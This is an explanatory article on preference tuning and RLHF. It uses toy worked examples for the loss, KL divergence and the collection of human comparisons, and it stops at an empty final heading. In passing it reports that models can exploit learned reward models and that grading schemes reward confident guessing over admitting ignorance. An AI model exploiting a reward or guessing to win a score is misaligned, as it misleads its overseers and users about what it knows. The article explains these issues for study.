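# Preference tuning with RLHF: learning from comparisons of model samples, and how its loss differs from the autoregressive loss

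## How a language model is trained before and after preferences come in

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers first train it to predict existing writing, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. In preference tuning, which comes later, the model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, a judge (a person or another AI model) picks the best one, and further training makes similar responses more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which OpenAI used in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and then to build the chatbot ChatGPT.

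Both kinds of training adjust the same probabilities. They differ in where the text comes from and in what counts as an improvement.

### Tokens, samples and the probability of a response

A model reads and produces text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a list of 128,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for each token on the list, and these probabilities add up to one. A program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special stop token. The drawn tokens form the response, and a response produced this way is called a sample. Two runs on the same prompt can give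 different samples, which a judge can then compare.

This example uses a toy model, with invented figures, that can give only three responses to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" To keep the sums short, "It's" counts as one token.

| Response | First token | Second token | Stop token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Canberra | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| It's Sydney | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.6 |
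| Good question | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each of which the model computes from the prompt and all the earlier tokens. For "It's Canberra" the product is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.2. Out of ten samples, about two name the right city, six name the wrong one and two don't answer the question. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token instead of sampling at random, would produce "It's Sydney" every time.

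Products of this kind shrink quickly. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Engineers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, the log probability of "It's Canberra" is log 0.8 + log 0.25 + log 1 = −0.223 − 1.386 + 0 = −1.609, which is also the logarithm of 0.2. A log probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the response. Training can make a response more likely only by raising the probability of one or more of its tokens, and a worse response may share some of those tokens. For example, raising the probability of "It's" makes "It's Sydney" more likely as well as "It's Canberra".

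### One loss, two kinds of text

Training needs a number to make smaller, and that number is the loss. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the autoregressive loss is the average of minus the log probability that the model gives to each actual next token:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The upright bar means "given". When the text is a response to a prompt, every term is also conditioned on the prompt. "Autoregressive" means that each token is conditioned on the ones before it.

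Suppose the training text answers the question with "It's Canberra". The three tokens contribute 0.223, 1.386 and 0, and the loss is their average, 0.536. The stop token contributes 0 because the toy model already gives it probability 1. Most of the loss comes from "Canberra", so a training step mostly raises that token's probability. If training raised it from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.305, and the probability of "Sydney" would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, since the two sum to 1. If the text had read "It's Sydney" instead, the initial loss would have been only 0.170. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or useful, and the next section covers the problems this causes.

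In this kind of training, the model predicts the next token at every position from the real tokens before it, and the loss depends only on the probability it gives to the real next token. The model never samples a response of its own.

Pretraining applies this loss to an enormous body of text. The smaller of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* was trained on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion, drawn from web pages, mathematics, code and long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, then applies the same loss to examples consisting of a prompt and the sort of answer the developers want, though developers usually restrict which tokens count toward the loss. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete training recipe developed at Amazon, starting from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model (a model fresh from pretraining). Its SFT set holds 9.01 million examples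 and 44.5 billion tokens, of which only 27.0 billion count toward the loss. The rest are system instructions, users' messages and tool output, which serve as context but which the model isn't trained to predict.

The source of the examples has changed a good deal. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them write demonstrations. The resulting SFT set covered about 13,000 prompts. Chang and colleagues used 17 public datasets without changing them or commissioning any human writing. Several of the datasets already contained responses generated by other language models.

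The effect of all this later training is easiest to see by comparing how two models continue the same text. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives both models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, begins with "George W. Bush" and continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order, a deadline under an internet gambling law, a fragment about plant varieties and a note on what day of the week 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that has been through SFT, RLHF and more, replies in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and served from January 2001 to January 2009, then stops.

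Both models had learned the fact, but the base model continued the prompt as if it were the start of a web page, which is what its loss had trained it to do. Comparing the two doesn't show how much of the change is due to preferences, because SFT alone teaches a model to answer a question rather than continue it. According to Lambert, SFT supplies the question-and-answer format, while RLHF shapes the manner and quality of the answer within it.

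### The three-step recipe, and how far a model has moved

Ouyang and colleagues describe the standard version of RLHF, which has three steps. The first is SFT on the contractors' demonstrations. In the second, the contractors rank several of the model's own responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any pair of prompt and response a single score. In the third, the language model writes new responses to about 31,000 further prompts, which have no human labels. The reward model scores these responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's token probabilities to make high-scoring responses more likely. The second and third steps can be repeated with new comparisons of responses from the latest model.

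In the third step, the language model is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses that training can change. The reward model only approximates what people prefer, so the objective normally also penalizes the policy's distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that tuning started from. This distance is usually measured with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

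In words: draw responses from the policy, ask for each one how many times likelier the policy makes it than the reference model does, take the logarithm, and average. As a formula, with a sum over all possible responses y,

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × log [policy(y) / reference(y)]

Suppose the toy model is the reference and gives "It's Canberra" a probability of 0.2, "It's Sydney" 0.6 and "Good question" 0.2. Tuning changes these to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so "It's Canberra" becomes three times as likely, "It's Sydney" becomes a third as likely, and "Good question" stays the same. The KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.2 × log ⅓ + 0.2 × log 1 = 0.659 − 0.220 + 0 = 0.439. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero for identical distributions.

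The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping them in the example gives 0.439 again only because tuning just exchanged two of the numbers. Suppose tuning had removed "Good question" and left Canberra at 0.8 and Sydney at 0.2. Averaged over the policy's samples, the divergence would be 0.889. Averaged over the reference model's samples, it would be infinite, because the reference model still produces a response that the policy never does. The version averaged over the policy's samples therefore puts a fairly small penalty on abandoning old responses and a large one on adding responses that the reference model would hardly ever have produced.

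A real model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute the sum exactly, so engineers estimate it from samples. They get the log ratio for each sampled response by adding the log ratios of its tokens, which they compute from both models' token probabilities.

### Where the method came from

Before human comparisons were used to train chatbots, Paul Christiano and colleagues used them in 2017 to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. People chose between short stretches of behaviour, and the researchers trained a reward predictor on those choices. The agents then learned to maximise the predicted reward. The researchers used comparisons because some goals are hard to write as a formula but easy for a person to recognise when shown two attempts.

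Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, training them to continue text in a given style and to summarise. The RLHF Book traces much of today's vocabulary to that paper, including the reward model and the use of KL. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues worked on summaries at a larger scale in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues, who describe their work as a direct application of the earlier method, broadened the tasks to whatever customers of OpenAI's API had been asking for, from brainstorming to rewriting.

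"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) reported that labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This result helps explain why RLHF spread quickly afterwards. The labelers were OpenAI's own contractors, which calls for some caution, but a separate group who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods, with small differences in how it collected the data.

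### Where preference tuning stands in 2026

In 2022, RLHF made up nearly all of the training after SFT. That training now also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name from the Tülu 3 project of 2024. In this method, a program checks the model's answers. In one of the training environments in NVIDIA's October 2026 report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the model writes a C++ solution to an olympiad-level programming problem, a computer compiles it and runs it against tests, and the reward is 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

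Training uses preferences where a program can't check which answer is better. A program could mark "It's Canberra" right and "It's Sydney" wrong by matching a string, but it couldn't tell which of two correct, differently worded answers would serve the person asking better. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that Arcee, the company that developed the model, prefers verifiable rewards wherever an objective check exists and falls back on a learned reward model for prompts without a clear right answer.

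Developers disagree more about when to do RLHF. Chang and colleagues train in eight sequential stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, software engineering and web search, and finally RLHF. They put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest of their rewards for a model to exploit, and a late stage leaves less time for that. The stage raised the model's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on the team's checks of instruction following and competition mathematics changed by at most 1.3 points. The win-rate gains are real and came where one would expect, but on creative writing the model still trails the original developer's tuned version of the same base model, which scores 60.3%.

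NVIDIA has used RLHF in different ways within the year. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), its researchers ran a main stage on 21 environments at once, then a stage on software engineering, then a separate RLHF stage. They also used a reward model trained on human preferences throughout the main stage, so preferences influenced training before the RLHF stage began. For the newer Nemotron 3.5 Super, they applied checkable rewards and RLHF together, then trained several specialist copies, including an "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF. To combine the specialists into a single model, they had that model write its own responses and trained it to reduce, token by token, its KL divergence from the teacher assigned to each prompt. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. NVIDIA released the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with only SFT and checkable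 rewards, without an RLHF stage.

DeepSeek still separates checkable tasks from uncheckable ones, but for tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* drops the usual reward model, which gives a single learned score. Instead, the model being trained does the grading, guided by written rubrics. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. The model is still trained on judgments of quality, but much less of the judgment comes directly from people.

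All of these accounts come from developers that chose to describe their recipes. Chang and colleagues complain that most published descriptions of this phase lack the detail needed to reproduce it. For the largest commercial models, outsiders mostly have to infer the order and weight of the stages.

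## Why predicting text well is not the same as answering well

Developers add preference tuning because a model can predict text almost perfectly and still answer badly. Suppose the question "What is the capital of Australia?" appears in the training text mostly on pages of quiz questions. The text that follows it is another quiz question 50% of the time, the common wrong answer "Sydney" 30% of the time, and the correct answer "Canberra" 20% of the time. These percentages are invented and separate from the toy model's probabilities.

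If each continuation counts as a single token, its loss is its negative log probability, measured in nats. The table compares a model whose probabilities match how often each continuation appears in the text with one that nearly always gives the right answer.

| Continuation | Share of the text | Copying model: probability | Copying model: loss | Useful model: probability | Useful model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
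| Another quiz question | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Sydney | 30% | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Canberra | 20% | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Average, weighted by share | | | 1.03 | | 3.69 |

The copying model has a much lower loss, but it gives the right answer only one time in five. With greedy decoding it never answers, because the most likely continuation is always another quiz question.

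No model can get an average loss below 1.03 on this text. The average loss is the entropy of the text, which is 1.03 whatever the model does, plus the KL divergence of the text's shares from the model's probabilities, which is zero for the copying model and 2.66 for the useful one. This divergence is averaged over the training text, so a model incurs a large loss whenever it gives little probability to something people often write, even if what they write is wrong. A bigger model or a longer training run would bring the probabilities closer to 50, 30 and 20 percent, so it wouldn't help the model answer well.

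### What the loss leaves out

Ouyang and colleagues call the language modeling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of preference data, goes further and describes likelihood as "largely orthogonal" to helpfulness, honesty and safety.

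A model learns facts through prediction, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Later training can make "Canberra" the usual answer only if the model has already learned the name. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data. Their benchmark results all fall on a single curve when plotted against validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. Some of those results are prediction losses on the correct answer, and the rest are accuracies on tests with fixed answers. These results show that prediction loss is a good guide to what a model is capable of, but they don't show which of its possible responses a user will get.

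*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts, gives more specific causes. One is that the loss doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Suppose a demonstration reads "Take 5 mg daily", and the model gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.3, with most of the remaining 0.7 on wrong doses. The loss on that token is 1.2 nats. If the model also gives "each day" a high probability and "daily" only 0.05, the loss on this harmless difference in wording is 3.0 nats, two and a half times the loss on the dose. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) repeats the diagnosis with the same contrast between made-up facts and synonyms. Both papers argue this without measuring it, so it remains unclear how much of a real model's loss comes from harmless variation.

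The loss also trains a model to imitate poor demonstrations, because every example counts whatever its quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary in CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles with summaries. For Reddit, the references were summaries that posters had written of their own posts. Random samples from a perfect imitator of those posters would beat the references in half of comparisons. Summaries from the team's preference-tuned models beat them more often than that.

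Another cause is that the model trains only on real text but answers questions by continuing from tokens it sampled itself. If one of those tokens is a mistake, the model may be in a situation that its training text hardly covers. Researchers call this exposure bias, and Stiennon and colleagues describe it as a shift in distribution during sampling. The problem is worse for longer responses. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the response off course, and the model never recovers, a 20-token response stays on course 82% of the time and a 500-token response only 0.7% of the time. Real models sometimes recover, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but they explain why Stiennon and colleagues expected human feedback to matter most for long responses.

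Learning by imitation has the same problem outside language. ALVINN, a 1988 neural network that steered a van, learned from a person's driving. The driver never strayed far from the road, so the network had no examples of how to get back to it. A later method, DAgger, lets the learner act and then asks an expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached. Judging a model's own samples has a similar advantage, because the judge sees the mistakes that model makes.

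Finally, a demonstration contains no information about what makes other responses bad. Two models might both give "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, while one puts the remaining 0.8 on "Sydney" and the other puts it on "The capital is Canberra". If the training text is "Canberra", the loss is 1.61 for both. A training step will lower the probability of the alternatives, but nothing in the example distinguishes a false answer from a good answer worded differently. A comparison in which a judge chose "Canberra" over "Sydney" does contain that information.

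### How imitation can train a model to guess

Demonstrations can also lead a model to make up facts. Suppose a contractor looks up the birthday of an obscure scientist and writes it down as the model answer. If the model hasn't already learned the date, training can lower the loss by storing this one date or by making the model more likely to give some date whenever a question asks for one. That second change also affects answers about people whose birthdays weren't in the training data. The best demonstration would be the date if the model has learned it and "I don't know" if it hasn't, but the contractor can't tell which case applies. This argument is associated with John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

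*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on information that was new to it. The model's rate of hallucination (plausible but false statements) first fell and then rose. This fits the argument only in part, because the initial fall runs against it.

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining creates a similar pressure even when the training text contains no errors. Suppose, for example, that the text contains the correct date after 90% of questions about an obscure person's birthday and "I don't know" after the other 10%, and that the model cannot work out the date. If the model copies these proportions and spreads the 90% evenly over 365 dates, its average loss is 5.63 nats, and nearly nine in ten of its answers are false. If it instead says "I don't know" 90% of the time, it gives far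 fewer false answers, but its loss rises to 7.39 nats.

The general proof turns a language model into a classifier. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then, for questions without a separate prompt,

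error rate of the model's samples ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. For a birthday that never appeared in training, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss, so the model must make many errors unless δ is large.

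The autoregressive loss keeps δ small. If the model's output contained too much or too little of the text above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, and training would tend to make that adjustment. The theory also gives an estimated minimum error rate for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

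The result applies to models trained only to predict. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid all errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know", though it would then be poorly calibrated. Later training could therefore reduce guessing, depending on what it rewards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right had a higher expected score. A judge who favours confident answers would create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. With a 90% threshold, for instance, a right answer would score one point, a wrong answer would lose nine and "I don't know" would score zero, so answering would raise the expected score only above 90% confidence.

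### Does likely text get better ratings?

A model's most probable response is not necessarily its best. Beam search looks for the most probable response by keeping several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of drawing one token at random. Stiennon and colleagues note that this often improves quality considerably but can also produce repetitive text.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also tested whether a supervised model's log probabilities predict which summaries people prefer. In pairs of summaries from the preference-tuned models, labelers chose the one with the higher log probability under the supervised model at most 50% of the time, no better than chance. The paper's reward models agreed with the labelers 62% of the time. Perfect agreement wasn't possible, since the researchers themselves agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Using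 a larger supervised model didn't reliably help. Length may explain part of the result, because every extra token lowers a summary's log probability, while labelers tended to prefer longer summaries.

Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. Validation loss began to worsen after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's score and people's ratings, so the team used the reward model's score to choose the final SFT model. One possible reason is that repeated training makes a model too sure of particular wordings, which raises the loss on other people's wordings even while the model's own responses improve.

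Both findings come from older models of the GPT-3 generation. In the closest recent test, *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), Yuan, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, separately on three datasets of answers written by people. They scored each response by subtracting its log probability under the original model from its log probability under the fine-tuned copy. A high score means that imitating people made the response more likely.

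The scores were very good at recognising human writing, ranking a person's answer above the chat model's in nearly every pair. But when Yuan and colleagues applied them to 5,000 comparisons from each of three preference datasets, the scores barely predicted which response people had preferred. Among responses of similar length, agreement fell to chance or below. This isn't a replication, because restricting the length left only 370 to 810 comparisons per dataset, and the score is a ratio of two probabilities rather than the plain log probability that Stiennon and colleagues used. It is still evidence that making a model's output more like human writing doesn't reliably make people prefer it.

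*HumT DumT* (2025) reports that people generally favoured responses with a less human-like tone in the preference data it examines. The difference was about 4% in PRISM, one of the datasets. For greetings, however, people leaned towards the more human-like version.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), however, found in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that lower validation loss did go with higher judged quality when they held the model, dataset and training recipe fixed. They tested fine-tuning on four customer datasets at Baseten, an AI infrastructure company. The rank correlations ran from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that ordering by lowest loss exactly matched ordering by highest quality. The relationship didn't carry over from one model family to another.

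The way O'Neill and colleagues made their data explains much of this. A model drafted each training answer, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised the draft until it passed. The researchers then scored the finished models by the same standard. Since every training answer met that standard, a model that predicts those answers well should meet it too. In the quiz text, by contrast, four out of five continuations are unhelpful.

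They also found no benefit from training past about two epochs. Validation loss rose, judged quality didn't improve, and the models got worse at following general instructions. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), however, reports the InstructGPT pattern, in which performance after SFT improved steadily over more epochs while validation loss climbed. The loss was still informative in that study, because models with higher loss gained less from later reinforcement learning.

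Loss can also improve with no visible gain in quality. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned copies of a model, saved at different points in pretraining, on the same set of dialogues. Later copies had lower loss on unseen dialogues from that set. But in chat comparisons they won nearly 50% of the time against the fully pretrained version, so judges saw little difference between them.

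Validation loss therefore seems reasonable for choosing between similar training runs on good demonstrations, but it is a poor way to choose between two responses. Even to compare training runs, developers often use other measures. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists earlier work that picked among saved versions of a model by reward-model score or the quality of generated responses.

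### How far good demonstrations can go

If the problem is bad training text, the obvious fix is to train on better text. In the best-known case for this, LIMA (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning or comparisons. Human evaluators judged its responses as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that a small set of examples can teach it the format and style of a good answer.

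The InstructGPT experiments partly support this, since fine-tuning GPT-3 on a small set of relevant demonstrations worked better than fine-tuning it on much larger sets of less relevant ones. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. Against a model trained on demonstrations for only about 13,000 prompts, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%. The public collections leaned towards tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

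*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) compared training datasets by their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) under the base model before fine-tuning. In many tasks and models, datasets with lower perplexity gave better results, and perplexity predicted those results better than topic similarity did. This suggests that good demonstrations stay close to what the model can already produce, which fits LIMA's conclusion. Such demonstrations would also reduce the risk of training a model to assert facts it hasn't learned.

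Careful demonstrations address two of the causes directly by replacing web pages with the kind of answer users want and by removing the poor examples. They could also discourage guessing, if their writers knew what the model knew. But they don't make the loss on a wrong dose larger than the loss on a synonym, they don't cover the model's own mistakes, and they contain no bad responses marked as bad.

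Advocates of RLHF sometimes sound too certain about how much these remaining problems matter in practice. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared their method with SFT on an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations. Their comparisons had taken thousands of labeler hours, and they couldn't afford to collect demonstrations on that scale. Some of their method's advantage over SFT might therefore have disappeared if the Reddit summaries had been better.

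A developer could also use the model's own responses as demonstrations, by sampling pairs of responses, asking a judge to choose the better one in each pair, and running SFT on the winners. Suppose the judge always prefers "Canberra" to the other two continuations and otherwise picks at random. "Canberra" makes up 20% of the copying model's samples but 36% of the winners. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would beat the copying model in 58% of comparisons, while one that always answered "Canberra" would win 90%.

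*Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves more generally that the gain from imitating winners depends on how much the responses differ in their average chance of being preferred, and that imitation can't reach the highest win rate when more than two responses are possible. Stricter filters or repeated rounds can do better. For example, a second round would raise the share of "Canberra" from 36% to 59%. But each round needs a judge, so this is already a simple form of preference tuning.

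### Asking better, and applying the goal afterwards

Another objection is that users can get good answers from a plain predictor by giving it the right context. If the quiz question came under the heading "Answer key, checked by a geography teacher", the next word in the training text might be "Canberra" 95% of the time. A model that matched these new frequencies would answer well without any change to its loss or training.

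Ouyang and colleagues tested how much GPT-3 improves when well-chosen text precedes the user's instruction. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for such text, and the team used the version that scored highest with the reward model. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 without this text 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with it 71% of the time, so the added text closed part of the gap with little effort.

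Prompting addresses the difference in goals, and to some extent the poor examples, because it draws out the better part of what a model has learned. It does less to stop a model from guessing when it doesn't know the answer. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. InstructGPT tended to follow this instruction, and GPT-3 was worse at it. DeepSeek-V3, a newer chat model that had been trained further after pretraining, also guessed. When Kalai and colleagues asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

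In the economics paper *Misaligned by Design* (2025), Autor, Caplin and colleagues question whether developers should build human goals into a training loss at all. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The usual approach is to multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99. They compared this with training on the ordinary loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards to reflect the greater harm of missed cases. The second approach did better in all five runs and at every epoch, even when they scored both by the weighted loss. They found the same advantage on CIFAR, a standard image classification dataset.

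Their explanation is that a network trained with the 99-to-1 weights moves its predictions towards pneumonia whatever the image shows. After that, telling a doubtful case from a clear one lowers the loss much less, so training improves that skill less. With the ordinary loss, the network first learns the probabilities, and a separate rule then turns them into decisions.

This is a serious answer to the complaint about doses and synonyms. It suggests that developers may do better to train for good predictions first and bring in the goal later, rather than simply giving important tokens more weight during pretraining. RLHF follows the same order, but it changes the model itself, while Autor and colleagues adjust only the model's output. Changing the model can make its calibration worse. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that its answers to multiple-choice questions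 were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

The X-ray results come from classifiers, however, and open-ended text lacks two things that made the later adjustment easy. An X-ray's label records whether the patient had pneumonia, so the network's output estimates what the doctor cares about. The copying model's 0.3 for "Sydney" accurately estimates how often people write "Sydney", regardless of how many of them are wrong. The doctor can also decide in advance how bad each kind of mistake is, because there are only two. Nobody can rate every possible response to every possible prompt in advance, but people can read two responses and say which they prefer.

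## Collecting comparisons from human judges

Asked for Australia's capital and shown the responses "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney", a person will probably pick the first. The developers store the prompt, the two responses and the choice as one comparison. A training set needs thousands of these, and how developers collect them affects what the model learns.

### Why judges compare responses

Developers could instead ask people to score each response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried this in early experiments. They report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people found it hard to give consistent, fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. Part of the difficulty is that people use scales differently. Suppose a strict judge gives "It's Canberra" 5 out of 7 and "It's Sydney" 2, while a lenient judge gives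 them 7 and 5. The strict judge's score for the right answer equals the lenient judge's score for the wrong one, although both judges ranked the answers in the same order.

Comparisons lose some information that scores keep. When a judge has to choose between "It's Sydney" and "Good question", the record doesn't show that both were bad. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, also notes that the winning response is often just the better of those on the screen. A plain choice also doesn't show how much better the winner was. Some developers, including the Google team behind the chatbot LaMDA, have preferred ratings for their training data.

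Another alternative to comparisons is to have people write the answers. Lambert argues that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and Stiennon and colleagues expect this to matter most for tasks where a demonstration takes rare skill or a lot of time. Some evidence suggests that comparisons can also train a model to give better answers than its teachers would write. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early chat assistant built at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose high-quality assistant replies, and crowd workers preferred the tuned model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. A model that imitated the writers perfectly would be preferred half the time. Bai and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for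 real-world tasks.

A demonstration provides more information than a comparison because it specifies every token of a good answer, while a choice between two responses provides at most one bit. Comparisons are also of little use until the model can produce some good responses.

### Choosing the prompts

Ouyang and colleagues began with prompts that their contractors wrote, because customers rarely sent instruction-like prompts to the original GPT-3. The contractors made up their own tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API. These prompts helped train a first instruction-following model, and customers' prompts to that model then supplied most of the data. Of the 33,207 prompts behind InstructGPT's comparisons, 26,584 came from customers and 6,623 from contractors.

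Customers' prompts reflect what people actually ask for, but they need more care. The team took them only from a test site where a notice told customers that OpenAI might train on their data. The team removed personal information and near-duplicates, and accepted no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer. Contractors had to guess what the customer wanted, so their instructions allowed them to skip very unclear prompts.

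The training prompts don't cover every kind of request. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT described several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few of their training prompts contained a false premise, and they suggest collecting prompts designed to expose such weaknesses.

At Anthropic, the same person wrote the prompt and judged the responses, so the judge knew what the prompt meant. Crowd workers chatted with a model about whatever they liked, saw two possible replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from the one they chose. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Lambert relays a question from John Schulman about whether someone other than the prompt's writer should choose, since people may favour replies that agree with them.

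### Drawing the samples

Drawing more samples makes the judge more likely to see a good response. Two random samples from the toy model are identical 44% of the time, and only 32% of pairs contain "It's Canberra" and a worse response. The chance of drawing both is 59% with four samples and 87% with nine. Long responses from a real model are seldom identical, but a larger set is still more likely to include a rare good answer.

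The samples can come from one model or from several. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from current and earlier models with the Reddit posters' own. Mixing sources tends to make the choice easier. Judges agreed with researchers least often, about 65% of the time, when the least proficient judges compared two varied samples from one tuned model. They agreed most often, about 85% of the time, when the most proficient judges compared a supervised model's sample with the poster's own summary. Comparisons between two models also show which model judges prefer. But pairs from a single model are closer to the task of training, which is to divide probability among that model's own responses.

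For the same reason, developers want the samples to come from the current model or a closely related one. When tuning swaps the toy model's probabilities for Canberra and Sydney, as in the earlier example, the share of pairs that compare "It's Sydney" with "Good question" falls from 24% to 8%, while the share that compare "It's Canberra" with "Good question" rises from 8% to 24%. The old comparisons would then concentrate on a choice that now seldom arises. A real model can change more than this and start writing responses that no judge has compared. A reward model trained on the old comparisons has to extrapolate to score them. Song describes the same mismatch when developers take responses from a fixed outside source, which takes fewer resources than generating new ones.

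The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to keep collecting comparisons as the model improves. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model this way and another only on comparisons of the original model's samples. Judges preferred the first model's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 71% for Reddit. When the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, collecting new comparisons made no clear difference. These style tasks needed only about 5,000 comparisons, whereas the summaries used 60,000.

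Bai and colleagues replaced the models in their chat interface roughly once a week for about five weeks. They report that this greatly improved the data and that crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting models. The workers probably also got better over the same period, which may explain part of the improvement, so the team also ran controlled experiments with the amount of data held fixed.

Developers call samples "on-policy" when they come from the current version of the model. Lambert notes that, for preference data, people use the term more loosely to cover samples from the current family of models. InstructGPT's comparisons fit this looser sense, since most of the samples came from its supervised models and only some from versions trained with reinforcement learning.

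### Instructions and the recorded choice

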